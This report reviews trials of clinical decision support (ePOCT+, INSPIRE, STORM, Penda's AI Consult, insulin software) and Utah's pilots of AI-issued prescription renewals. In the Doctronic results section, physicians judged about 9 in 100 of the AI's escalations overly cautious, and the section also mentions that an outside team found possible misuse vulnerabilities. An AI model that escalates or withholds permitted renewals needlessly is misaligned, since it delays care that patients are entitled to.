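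Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a fever and a cough. The tablet prompts the health worker for the child's symptoms and lists what to examine and which tests to run. These might include a malaria test, an oxygen reading from a pulse oximeter and a blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. The tablet then proposes a diagnosis and treatment, which the health worker can reject. The experts based the logic on national and international guidelines and on earlier algorithms.

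At first visits, 23.2% of children received an antibiotic at the ePOCT+ facilities, compared with 70.1% at the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients and facilities, the gap was 46.4 percentage points. These figures exclude children whose health worker did not complete the consultation on the tablet, nearly a quarter of those at the ePOCT+ facilities. When Tan and colleagues assumed that all the excluded children, in both groups, had received an antibiotic, the shares were about 42% and 73%, and the adjusted gap was 34.2 points. The smaller gap is safer to quote, and it is still about six times Kwan's average.

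Health workers recorded their own prescriptions, which could also have affected the result. The review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children with suspected infections* includes a smaller ePOCT+ study in which an outside observer sat in on 450 consultations. The antibiotic prescribing rate was 37.3% with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without it. This 39-percentage-point difference falls between the two estimates from the main trial.

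The margin of error is wide for such a large trial, because children at the same clinic tend to be treated alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by a correction:

correction = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinic. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the clinic makes no difference to treatment and 1 if every patient at a clinic gets the same treatment. In Tanzania, *ρ* for antibiotics was 0.3 and each ePOCT+ facility contributed about 820 consultations to the main analysis, so the correction is about 247. The 16,381 consultations therefore gave roughly as much information as 66 unrelated ones. As a result, the confidence interval for the 46.4-point gap runs from 35 to 58 points, which still leaves no real doubt that prescribing fell.

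Prescribing fewer antibiotics did not seem to harm the children. A week after the visit, 3.7% in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the other group had not improved or had needed an unplanned hospital stay. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and eleven in the other, too few deaths for a useful comparison. About 7% in each group had taken further medicine after the visit, so families don't seem to have replaced the missing antibiotics from elsewhere.

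The software's share of the effect is less clear, because the ePOCT+ facilities also received the CRP tests and oximeters, visits from mentors every two or three months, and group messages comparing their antibiotic prescribing with that of other facilities. The usual-care facilities got tablets and refresher training but none of these. Tan and colleagues point out that similar algorithms in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced antibiotic prescribing less or not at all.

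An earlier Tanzanian trial gives some idea of how much an algorithm's medical content matters. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests for the management of febrile illnesses* compared a predecessor of ePOCT+ with ALMANACH, an electronic algorithm that did not use the extra blood tests. Children were randomly assigned to one of the two. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 11.5% of children with the ePOCT+ predecessor and 29.7% with ALMANACH. People had written both sets of rules, so the difference must come from the content of the rules, including the tests.

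ePOCT+ has since had similar results in Rwanda. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, found that 24.5% of children received antibiotics at health centres with the tool and 70.5% at those without it. The researchers assigned the 32 centres by geography and not at random, which makes the evidence weaker. Hospital admissions were about twice as common in the ePOCT+ group. They did not rise when the comparison centres later adopted the tool, so the first group may simply have had sicker patients.

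### INSPIRE and the risk of resistant infection

Doctors often give hospital patients extended-spectrum antibiotics, which also work against bacteria that resist the standard drugs, although few of these patients have a resistant infection. The INSPIRE trials tested prompts that used an estimate of each patient's risk of having one. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) describes the pneumonia trial, which took place at 59 community hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company.

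Suppose the woman on warfarin is admitted with pneumonia and her doctor orders cefepime, an extended-spectrum antibiotic. The software estimates the probability that she is infected with *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that cefepime covers and the standard antibiotics don't. If the estimate is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard antibiotic, and the doctor can switch to ceftriaxone with one click or keep the cefepime. An expert panel chose the 10% threshold.

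The estimate comes from a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups through a series of questions. In an invented example, the first question is whether the patient has had a resistant infection before, and the next is whether she was in hospital during the past year. If her answers put her in a group of 8,000 earlier patients, 120 of whom had *Pseudomonas*, her estimated risk is 1.5%. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers built a separate tree for each organism and type of infection. An algorithm worked through more than 60 variables in datasets that covered 927,008 patients.

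These trees fall on the border between rule-based support and machine learning. A finished tree is a list of if-then rules that a doctor could read, and is much simpler than the hundreds of trees in a boosted-tree model. But an algorithm found the rules in the data, which fits the usual definition of machine learning better than that of a regression score. INSPIRE may therefore be the best randomised evidence that machine learning changes prescriptions, although people rarely describe it that way.

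The share of pneumonia patients who received any extended-spectrum antibiotic in their first three days fell from 50.0% to 38.1% in the hospitals with prompts and from 51.5% to 50.1% in the other hospitals. The fall was 10.5 percentage points larger with prompts. The main outcome, which also counted how many of these drugs patients received and on how many days, fell by 28.4% relative to the other hospitals. Transfers to intensive care and length of hospital stay did not differ significantly between the two groups.

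The other three trials had similar results, with relative reductions of 17.4% in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024), 28% in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (2025) and 35% in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025). The same subtraction gives 11.4 fewer patients per 100 on these drugs for skin infections and 12.5 fewer for abdominal infections. A later analysis, summarised in CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, found that the reductions lasted beyond the first three days.

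The pneumonia prompt would have looked like a failure if judged only by its alert log. Of the 4,718 patients whose doctors saw the prompt, only 591 (12.5%) were switched to a standard antibiotic. They made up 2.6% of all pneumonia patients in the prompt hospitals. A larger part of the change came earlier, when doctors chose the first drug. They picked an extended-spectrum antibiotic for 26.1% of patients in the prompt hospitals and 35.5% in the others, a difference of 9.4 points. So roughly four-fifths of the effect involved orders that didn't need to trigger a prompt.

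Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that most of their patients were at low risk. They may also have learned this from the education and the reports on their own prescribing that came with the prompts. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate these effects, but they think the prompt played a prominent part because education and feedback usually take longer to work.

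The model may have contributed little to the programme's effect. It classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, so a hospital could have shown the same message to everyone and reached nearly the same patients. A hand-written rule that made an exception for anyone with a previous resistant infection would have covered about 90% of them. Still, a doctor may trust an estimate for the individual patient more than a general reminder, and having the estimate in the record gives the doctor some protection if the infection later proves resistant. To measure this, a trial would have to compare the personal estimate with a message that gave only the hospital's average. NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025) quotes an editorial that called for research into why the programme worked.

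### STORM and required case reviews

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, uses a statistical model called STORM to estimate which patients on opioids are likely to have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. In 2018 it required its medical centres to have a team review the care of every patient in the highest-risk 1%. It later extended this requirement to the highest-risk 5%, and the 140 centres were randomly assigned to make the change earlier or later.

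The trial compared 44,042 patients whose scores fell between the old threshold and the new one. The model scored patients in both groups, and doctors had access to the dashboard throughout. The groups differed in whether patients were labelled "very high risk" and the centre had to carry out a review, so the trial tests the effect of the label and the review rather than the effect of the model.

The share of patients who received a review rose from 4.2% to 29.8%. The rate of recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events did not change, but after statistical adjustment the odds of death within about four months were 22% lower. The researchers added this outcome after the trial had started, and the unadjusted death rates were almost identical, at 6.7% without the requirement and 6.9% with it.

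The reviews alone can hardly explain such a large reduction in deaths. Cutting the odds by 22% would lower a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, or 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only about 26 more patients per 100 had a review. If the whole benefit came from those extra reviews, they would have prevented about 5 of the roughly 7 deaths expected per 100 reviewed patients. The label may have changed care in other ways, or the true effect may be smaller.

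In a later analysis, *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients with opioid prescriptions*, Auty, Barr and Frakt (2023) found that the required review was associated with higher odds of death among high-risk patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The odds were higher still if doctors stopped the opioids after the review. Doctors may have stopped opioids in the patients they were most worried about, so this second comparison doesn't prove that stopping the opioids caused the increase.

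STORM's more basic limitation for estimating dependence is that the trial did not report how many opioid prescriptions doctors changed. Its main outcomes were adverse events, reviews and the number of safety measures, such as a supply of naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Patients under the wider requirement received an average of 0.5 more safety measures.

A newer trial measures prescriptions and partly separates the effect of a model from that of a prompt. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) describes a boosted-tree model that identifies patients at high risk of an opioid overdose. The trial randomly assigned primary care practices to one of three groups. Doctors in the first group see nothing new, and those in the second see a flag on the patient's record that doesn't interrupt them. Doctors in the third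 see the flag and also get prompts, one with a naloxone order already selected and others that request a justification for a risky opioid prescription.

Comparing the second group with the first will show the effect of the model's flag alone, and comparing the third with the second will show what the prompts add. The main outcome gives each patient up to three points: one for having naloxone, one for a low opioid dose or none, and one for not combining opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Gellad expects results by mid-2027. The trial won't show whether the prompts would work as well for patients selected by a simple rule, because no group receives prompts without the model.

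### How many machine-learning trials measure prescribing

Most randomised trials of medical AI have tested detection tools. A 2024 review by Han and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 86 trials of AI in clinical practice, more than half of them in gastroenterology or radiology. A typical trial tested whether software helped doctors find more polyps during a colonoscopy. Four-fifths of the trials had a positive main result, but usually for diagnosis rather than treatment.

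Few trials of machine learning have measured drug orders directly. The clearest cases are mPROVEN, which has no results yet, and the four INSPIRE trials, whose results all come from one hospital company. The INSPIRE trials used decision trees, and if those don't count as machine learning, only mPROVEN is left. There are probably other such trials, but the randomised evidence is clearly thin compared with the 122 trials in Kwan's analysis. Other trials of learned models have measured related outcomes, namely treatment errors or blood glucose.

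Language models are newer still, and some of their trials use written cases. In an American trial published in 2025, 92 doctors worked through cases involving treatment decisions, some with GPT-4 and others with only their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. Current models are far more capable, but the trial's larger limitation as a measure of prescribing is that nobody received a drug based on the answers.

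### The Penda Health study

The best-known study of a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's entries during a visit. For example, if the clinician records a child's symptoms and then an antibiotic, the model compares the two and returns a colour. Green means it found no problem, yellow means the clinician may want to reconsider something, and red means there may be a serious error. The clinician has to look at a red warning before going on, but makes the decision in every case.

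The 2025 study compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of a sample of visits. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool. Treatment errors were 13% less common, with about 7 fewer affected visits in every 100.

These two figures imply that about 54 of every 100 visits without the tool contained a treatment error, since 7 is 13% of 54. The raters must have counted many minor faults, and a treatment error could be missing advice as well as a wrong drug. So the tool probably changed well under 7 prescriptions per 100 visits, unless it also changed many that the raters would have accepted either way.

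The raters also saw only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and a well-documented visit may look better than an identical visit with sparse notes. Penda coached its staff to use the tool, so the result, as with ePOCT+, reflects a whole programme and not just a model. The share of patients who said they had not recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped to run the study, which tested its own model.

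Even so, this is important evidence, because clinicians used the tool with real patients on a large scale. Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on. They seem to have learned to avoid the errors, much as INSPIRE's doctors changed their first choice of antibiotic. Penda later planned a randomised trial with PATH, a health nonprofit, to measure whether patients recover better with the tool.

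### Insulin dosing

Trials of insulin software usually test whether it does as well as a specialist. A trial published in 2020 included 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. Doctors adjusted the insulin doses of some participants, and DreaMed's Advisor Pro recommended the adjustments for the others. Participants' glucose was in the target range about 50% of the time with the software and 52% with the doctors, so the software met the trial's standard for being no worse.

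A 2025 trial from Shanghai compared insulin doses set by a system trained on hospital records with doses set by senior doctors, in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients' blood glucose was in the target range about 76% of the time with the system and 74% with the doctors, close enough for the system to count as no worse.

The doses in the software groups of these trials depended heavily on the software, which calculated them, even when the result was "no difference" because patients did about equally well. To find out how many doses the software changed, researchers would have to compare its dose for each patient with the one a doctor would have chosen. The same applies to trials of automated insulin delivery, which also mostly report glucose levels.

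In another trial, researchers at Stanford studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes and gave some of them a smart speaker that asked about their glucose each day and told them how much insulin to take. Half of this group reached a suitable dose within 15 days, while it took more than 56 days for half of the group with ordinary care to do so. The label "AI" can easily mislead here, because the speaker used machine learning to understand speech, but the doses followed a protocol that clinicians had set in advance. The trial therefore did not test learned dosing.

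### Why the effect sizes don't rank the technologies

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Tool | Logic behind the advice | What came with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwan's 122 trials | Mostly hand-written rules | Varied | 5.8 more patients per 100 received the intended care |
| ePOCT+ | Hand-written rules | Blood tests, oximeters, mentoring | 34 to 46 fewer children per 100 received antibiotics |
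| INSPIRE, pneumonia | Decision trees learned from data | Education, feedback | 10.5 fewer patients per 100 received extended-spectrum antibiotics |
| STORM | Statistical risk model | Required case review | Change in prescriptions not reported |
| AI Consult | Language model | Coaching | About 7 fewer visits per 100 with a treatment error |
| Advisor Pro | Dosing algorithm | Replaced doctors' adjustments | Glucose control no worse |

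The Tanzanian clinics had far more room to reduce prescribing, because they were giving antibiotics to 70% of sick children, most of whom did not need them. A clinic that gave antibiotics to 30% could not cut its rate by 46 points with any tool. The differences in the last column therefore don't show that hand-written rules are several times as powerful as machine learning.

The tasks also differed. INSPIRE's doctors only had to replace one antibiotic with another, while the Tanzanian health workers had to send a child home with none. In Kenya, the language model checked for any mistake in any kind of visit, and most visits contained nothing as easy to correct as an unnecessary antibiotic. The outcomes differed too, because prescriptions are easy to count but two doctors can disagree about whether a treatment was an error.

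A fair ranking would need a trial in which machine learning and rule-based software advised on the same decision, and none of these trials did that. The comparison of ePOCT+'s predecessor with ALMANACH tested one set of hand-written rules against another, and the insulin trials compared software with doctors. INSPIRE's hospitals would be a good place for such a trial. Some could keep the decision trees while others used the rule that exempts only patients with a previous resistant infection, and both groups would get the same prompt, education and feedback. If extended-spectrum prescribing fell equally in the two groups, the hospitals could do without the decision trees.

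## Utah's pilots of AI-issued prescriptions

An insulin pump can change a dose without anyone's approval, but a clinician still has to prescribe the insulin. Utah is running pilots that are meant to let AI issue prescriptions. The first, announced by the state in January 2026, covers renewals through Doctronic, a telehealth company with a medical chatbot. In August 2026, a physician still reviewed every Doctronic renewal before it went to the pharmacy, so the software had not yet prescribed anything by itself. Another pilot began in October 2026 and covers new prescriptions for acne.

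### The legal arrangement

An American prescription often includes several refills, which a pharmacist can dispense without asking the doctor again. When the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription and that they are not paid for the requests patients email them. She thinks these problems are real enough to justify analyzing the pilot rather than dismissing it outright.

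Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator responsible for that rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

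Every renewal carries a physician's name, even in the later phases, when no physician will have seen it in advance. A researcher who looked only at signatures would wrongly conclude that a doctor had made the decision, but Doctronic has to tell pharmacists which renewals come from the AI.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. The agreement and the company's own description, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), set out the process:

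1. Doctronic checks that he is in Utah, and an outside service verifies his identity.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his.
3. Doctronic looks up his prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
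4. A chatbot interviews him. It covers how he takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works, side effects, his other drugs and supplements, recent changes in his health and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. The software checks for interactions, allergies and contraindications in First Databank's commercial drug database.
6. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
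7. The renewal goes to his pharmacy, after a physician's review if the pilot is still in its first phase. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point and must see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

The drug has to be on a fixed list of about 190. The list includes contraceptives and common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, but leaves out controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. It does not fully match its description in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That should rule out warfarin, but the list includes levothyroxine, for which doctors regularly test thyroid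 function, and apixaban, a newer blood thinner for which the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results.

### What the language model does

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's AI as based on a large language model. Such a model can conduct the interview and interpret the answers. Reading the photograph is also a task for machine learning. Much of the rest is conventional software. The drug list, the comparison with the Surescripts record, the interaction check and the limit on renewals could all have been part of a clinic's rule-based renewal protocol.

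It is less clear what produces the final recommendation. Under the agreement, the system applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to the patient's answers. The language model might weigh the answers itself, or it might turn them into structured facts that the software then checks against written rules.

Either way, the result depends on the model. If the man mentions that he gets dizzy when he stands up, the model has to identify this as a possible side effect of lisinopril. A simple rule could then send every patient with a new side effect to a physician. But if the model records "no side effects", the rule won't send him to a physician, much as an interaction alert fails when warfarin is missing from the medication list. A second layer of AI reviews Doctronic's conversations for errors and may catch some of these omissions.

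The main evidence in Doctronic's application was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. This shows some general medical competence, but urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. A patient in urgent care usually describes a new problem, whereas someone renewing a drug may feel well while their kidney function worsens.

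### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review the recommendation agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

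These percentages are easier to compare as shares of all requests:

| Result | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it too cautious | 9 |

The accounts of the results don't give the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small. If there were 100 requests, 97% would mean 70 of 72 recommended renewals, and the true rate could plausibly be from 90% to 99%. With 1,000 requests, the range would narrow to about 95.5% to 98%.

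Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, as Fierce Healthcare also reports, although the state has since started an independent review. Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot had failed to ask about a symptom or had misunderstood the answer, the reviewer could easily have approved the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. An independent physician who interviewed some of the patients again would be a much better check.

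The 91% is a better measure of agreement than the 97%. The second physician saw cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have rejected some of the renewals that the first approved.

In its slides, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages cast some doubt on this. If the first physicians' objections had been random differences of opinion, second physicians should have approved about 91% of the disputed cases, but they approved only about two-thirds (6 of the 9 percentage points). With a small sample this could be chance, but it suggests that some objections concerned real gaps in the information.

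The disagreements don't seem to have involved serious danger. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Using a published scale, Doctronic itself rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

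When the AI declined to recommend renewal, a telehealth appointment followed, according to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). So even with a physician reviewing everything, the software was already affecting which patients got a quick renewal. About 9 of every 100 requests were escalated unnecessarily, in the physician's view. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

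### Which phase applies

The agreement has three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Prescribing reaches the highest level of dependence on the software only in phases two and three.

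Some descriptions make the pilot sound further along than it is. Doctronic states on a web page updated in July 2026 that a physician does not need to approve each renewal. That will be true in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare reported seven months into the pilot that it was still in phase one. Co-founder Matt Pavelle said that the AI did all the work but there were still "doctors in the loop". The physicians' requests for more information also suggest that they did more than approve whatever the AI recommended.

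Accounts also differ on when phase one ends. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients across all drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office changed the terms. The pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

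This is a much stricter requirement. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, mental health and eye drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance. Blood-pressure drugs could move to phase two while glaucoma drops and blood thinners remain in phase one.

Phase one's 250 prescriptions per group can show whether the system usually agrees with physicians, but they are too few to show that serious mistakes are very rare. If the AI made a serious mistake in one renewal in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%.

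The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. The office says it would have to approve any extension, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office to call for the programme's immediate suspension. The board said it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

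The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. They added that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

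This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it didn't address the more important question of what should happen once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians focused on that question in its own letter, acknowledging the reviews in phase one but objecting to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

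### The comparison with ordinary renewals

The office gave a fuller defence in its memorandum of 6 May, which considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's EHR. A Surescripts record shows which drugs the patient has received, but not a recent blood pressure reading, a new diagnosis or a doctor's reason for stopping a drug. The office admitted that an EHR would allow a better decision, but argued that many existing renewals also happen without one, or without anyone looking at it closely.

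Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills of non-controlled drugs when they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed if the drug is on file at that pharmacy. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. In ordinary clinics, a covering clinician may work through a queue of renewal requests with little review of recent tests.

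The comparison with clinics is the most relevant, because those renewals also concern long-term drugs, but it has the weakest evidence. The office concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review each request are limited, and it cites only an article about medication errors when records don't transfer between providers. An AI interview could well be an improvement if clinicians usually spend ten seconds on a request, but it could be worse if most of them check the latest blood tests first.

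Drug Topics (2026) published the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while Doctronic's chatbot can't. A pharmacist may also know the patient. The office accepted much of this, calling the comparison with pharmacists "not a complete defense", and wrote that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The office still decided against making the EHR compulsory, because a strict requirement might exclude many of the people who would benefit most from the service. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

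It also proposed stricter conditions for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which can cause bleeding, the system would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need to see a physician after about 90 days. These safeguards are hand-written rules. If the state adopts more of them, the language model will mainly serve to collect accurate answers and will have less influence over what happens next.

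The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

### Legion, Nolla and August

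Utah has approved three more companies to issue prescriptions with AI. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says the pilot excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and that the AI must immediately pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

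Legion must meet numerical targets that Doctronic's original agreement lacks. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the state measured agreement the same way in both pilots, Doctronic's early results would fail the first target, even at the higher figure of 97%. The state could still let Doctronic advance, because its terms list agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no minimum.

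Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI can start a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults can get creams and other topical drugs for acne through an app, without a visit. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills, and it doesn't treat severe acne or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. The system may therefore use machine learning to assess how severe the acne is, while hand-written rules strictly limit which drugs it can prescribe.

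The table compares the review stages, using ASCO AI in Oncology's account for Nolla.

| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews all afterwards | Physician reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Each week |

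The state's account of Nolla's stages is stricter. In it, two independent physicians approve prescriptions at first, and the AI can issue them itself only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops "across hundreds of cases". This may be a general template for such pilots rather than Nolla's exact schedule. In both versions, a physician approves the first prescriptions, so Nolla's pilot did not begin with the AI deciding alone either.

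August AI's pilot covers routine renewals, again with a physician's review first, and had not begun by early October 2026.

Utah can waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system probably is a device under the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support, because it analyses images and deals directly with patients.

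### The pilots' share of American prescriptions

American pharmacies fill roughly four to seven billion prescriptions a year, depending mainly on whether a 90-day supply counts as one prescription or three. Doctronic has to report its number of renewals to Utah every month, but the accounts of its results give only percentages. The review stages still allow a rough comparison with the national total.

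If Doctronic completed phase one in nine drug groups and phase two, and Legion and Nolla completed their first two stages, all within a year, the total would be 5,100 prescriptions (2,250 + 1,000 + 1,250 + 600). This assumes one prescription per patient in the stages that count patients. The total is about one in a million of the five billion prescriptions. Utah has about 1% of the American population, so the share there would be around one in 10,000. Physicians would have approved about half of the 5,100 in advance, so the AI would have decided even fewer.

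The share could grow quickly if the later phases go well, because they have no limit on the number of patients. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that renewals make up roughly 80% of "medication activity", though it doesn't define the term. If the term means prescriptions, an AI that handled one in 20 renewals nationwide would issue about 200 million a year. Utah's AI office has told the medical board that it has about 40 more pilot proposals to evaluate.

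## Mistaken beliefs about AI in prescribing and their effect on oversight debates

When Fortune (2026) reported in January that an AI system was prescribing medication in Utah with "no doctor required", a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. Many patients, by contrast, don't know about AI that their own doctors use.

Overstating AI's role could lead to bad rules, for example by drawing regulators' attention away from the ordinary software that checks most orders. But showing that people hold mistaken beliefs is much easier than showing that those beliefs have changed a law or a hospital's priorities.

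### What patients think their doctors use

The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 American adults. Pew asked whether, as far as they knew, any doctor or other provider had "ever used artificial intelligence (AI) as part of your healthcare". Sixteen percent said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said yes, compared with 11% of those with a high school diploma or less. Both groups were about equally likely to be unsure.

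Many of the 37% are probably wrong. The question covers a person's whole life and any part of their care, so an AI-drafted note would count. About 30% of doctors said in early 2026 that they used AI to write care plans, progress notes or discharge instructions. If a patient had seen four doctors, each with a 30% chance of using such a tool, the chance that at least one used it would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. (The four doctors are invented, and a doctor who uses AI may not have used it for that patient.)

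Healthcare Dive, a news site, compared patients' uncertainty with the 71% of hospitals that have predictive AI. The contrast suggests that patients overlook a lot of software, but the 71% is a share of hospitals and counts ordinary regression as predictive AI, so it isn't the correct answer to Pew's question.

Older adults seem slightly more aware of AI than they were. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that the share of people aged 50 and over who believed their provider used AI rose from 8% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. Six in ten still didn't know whether their provider used it. Only 9% said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care.

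In AARP's survey, people who thought their provider used AI mostly had paperwork in mind. Of this group, 69% thought it summarised conversations during appointments, 55% that it wrote messages to patients, and 50% that it created care plans or discharge instructions. Doctors report fairly similar uses, so people who know about AI in medicine don't necessarily exaggerate what it does.

Some of the 16% in Pew's survey may still be wrong. A patient who sees a warning on the doctor's screen could easily mistake a hand-written rule for AI. Only 22% of those who said yes felt they understood very or extremely well how their provider had used AI. Neither Pew nor AARP compared people's answers with the software their doctors had, so the surveys can't show how many people overestimate AI's role in their care.

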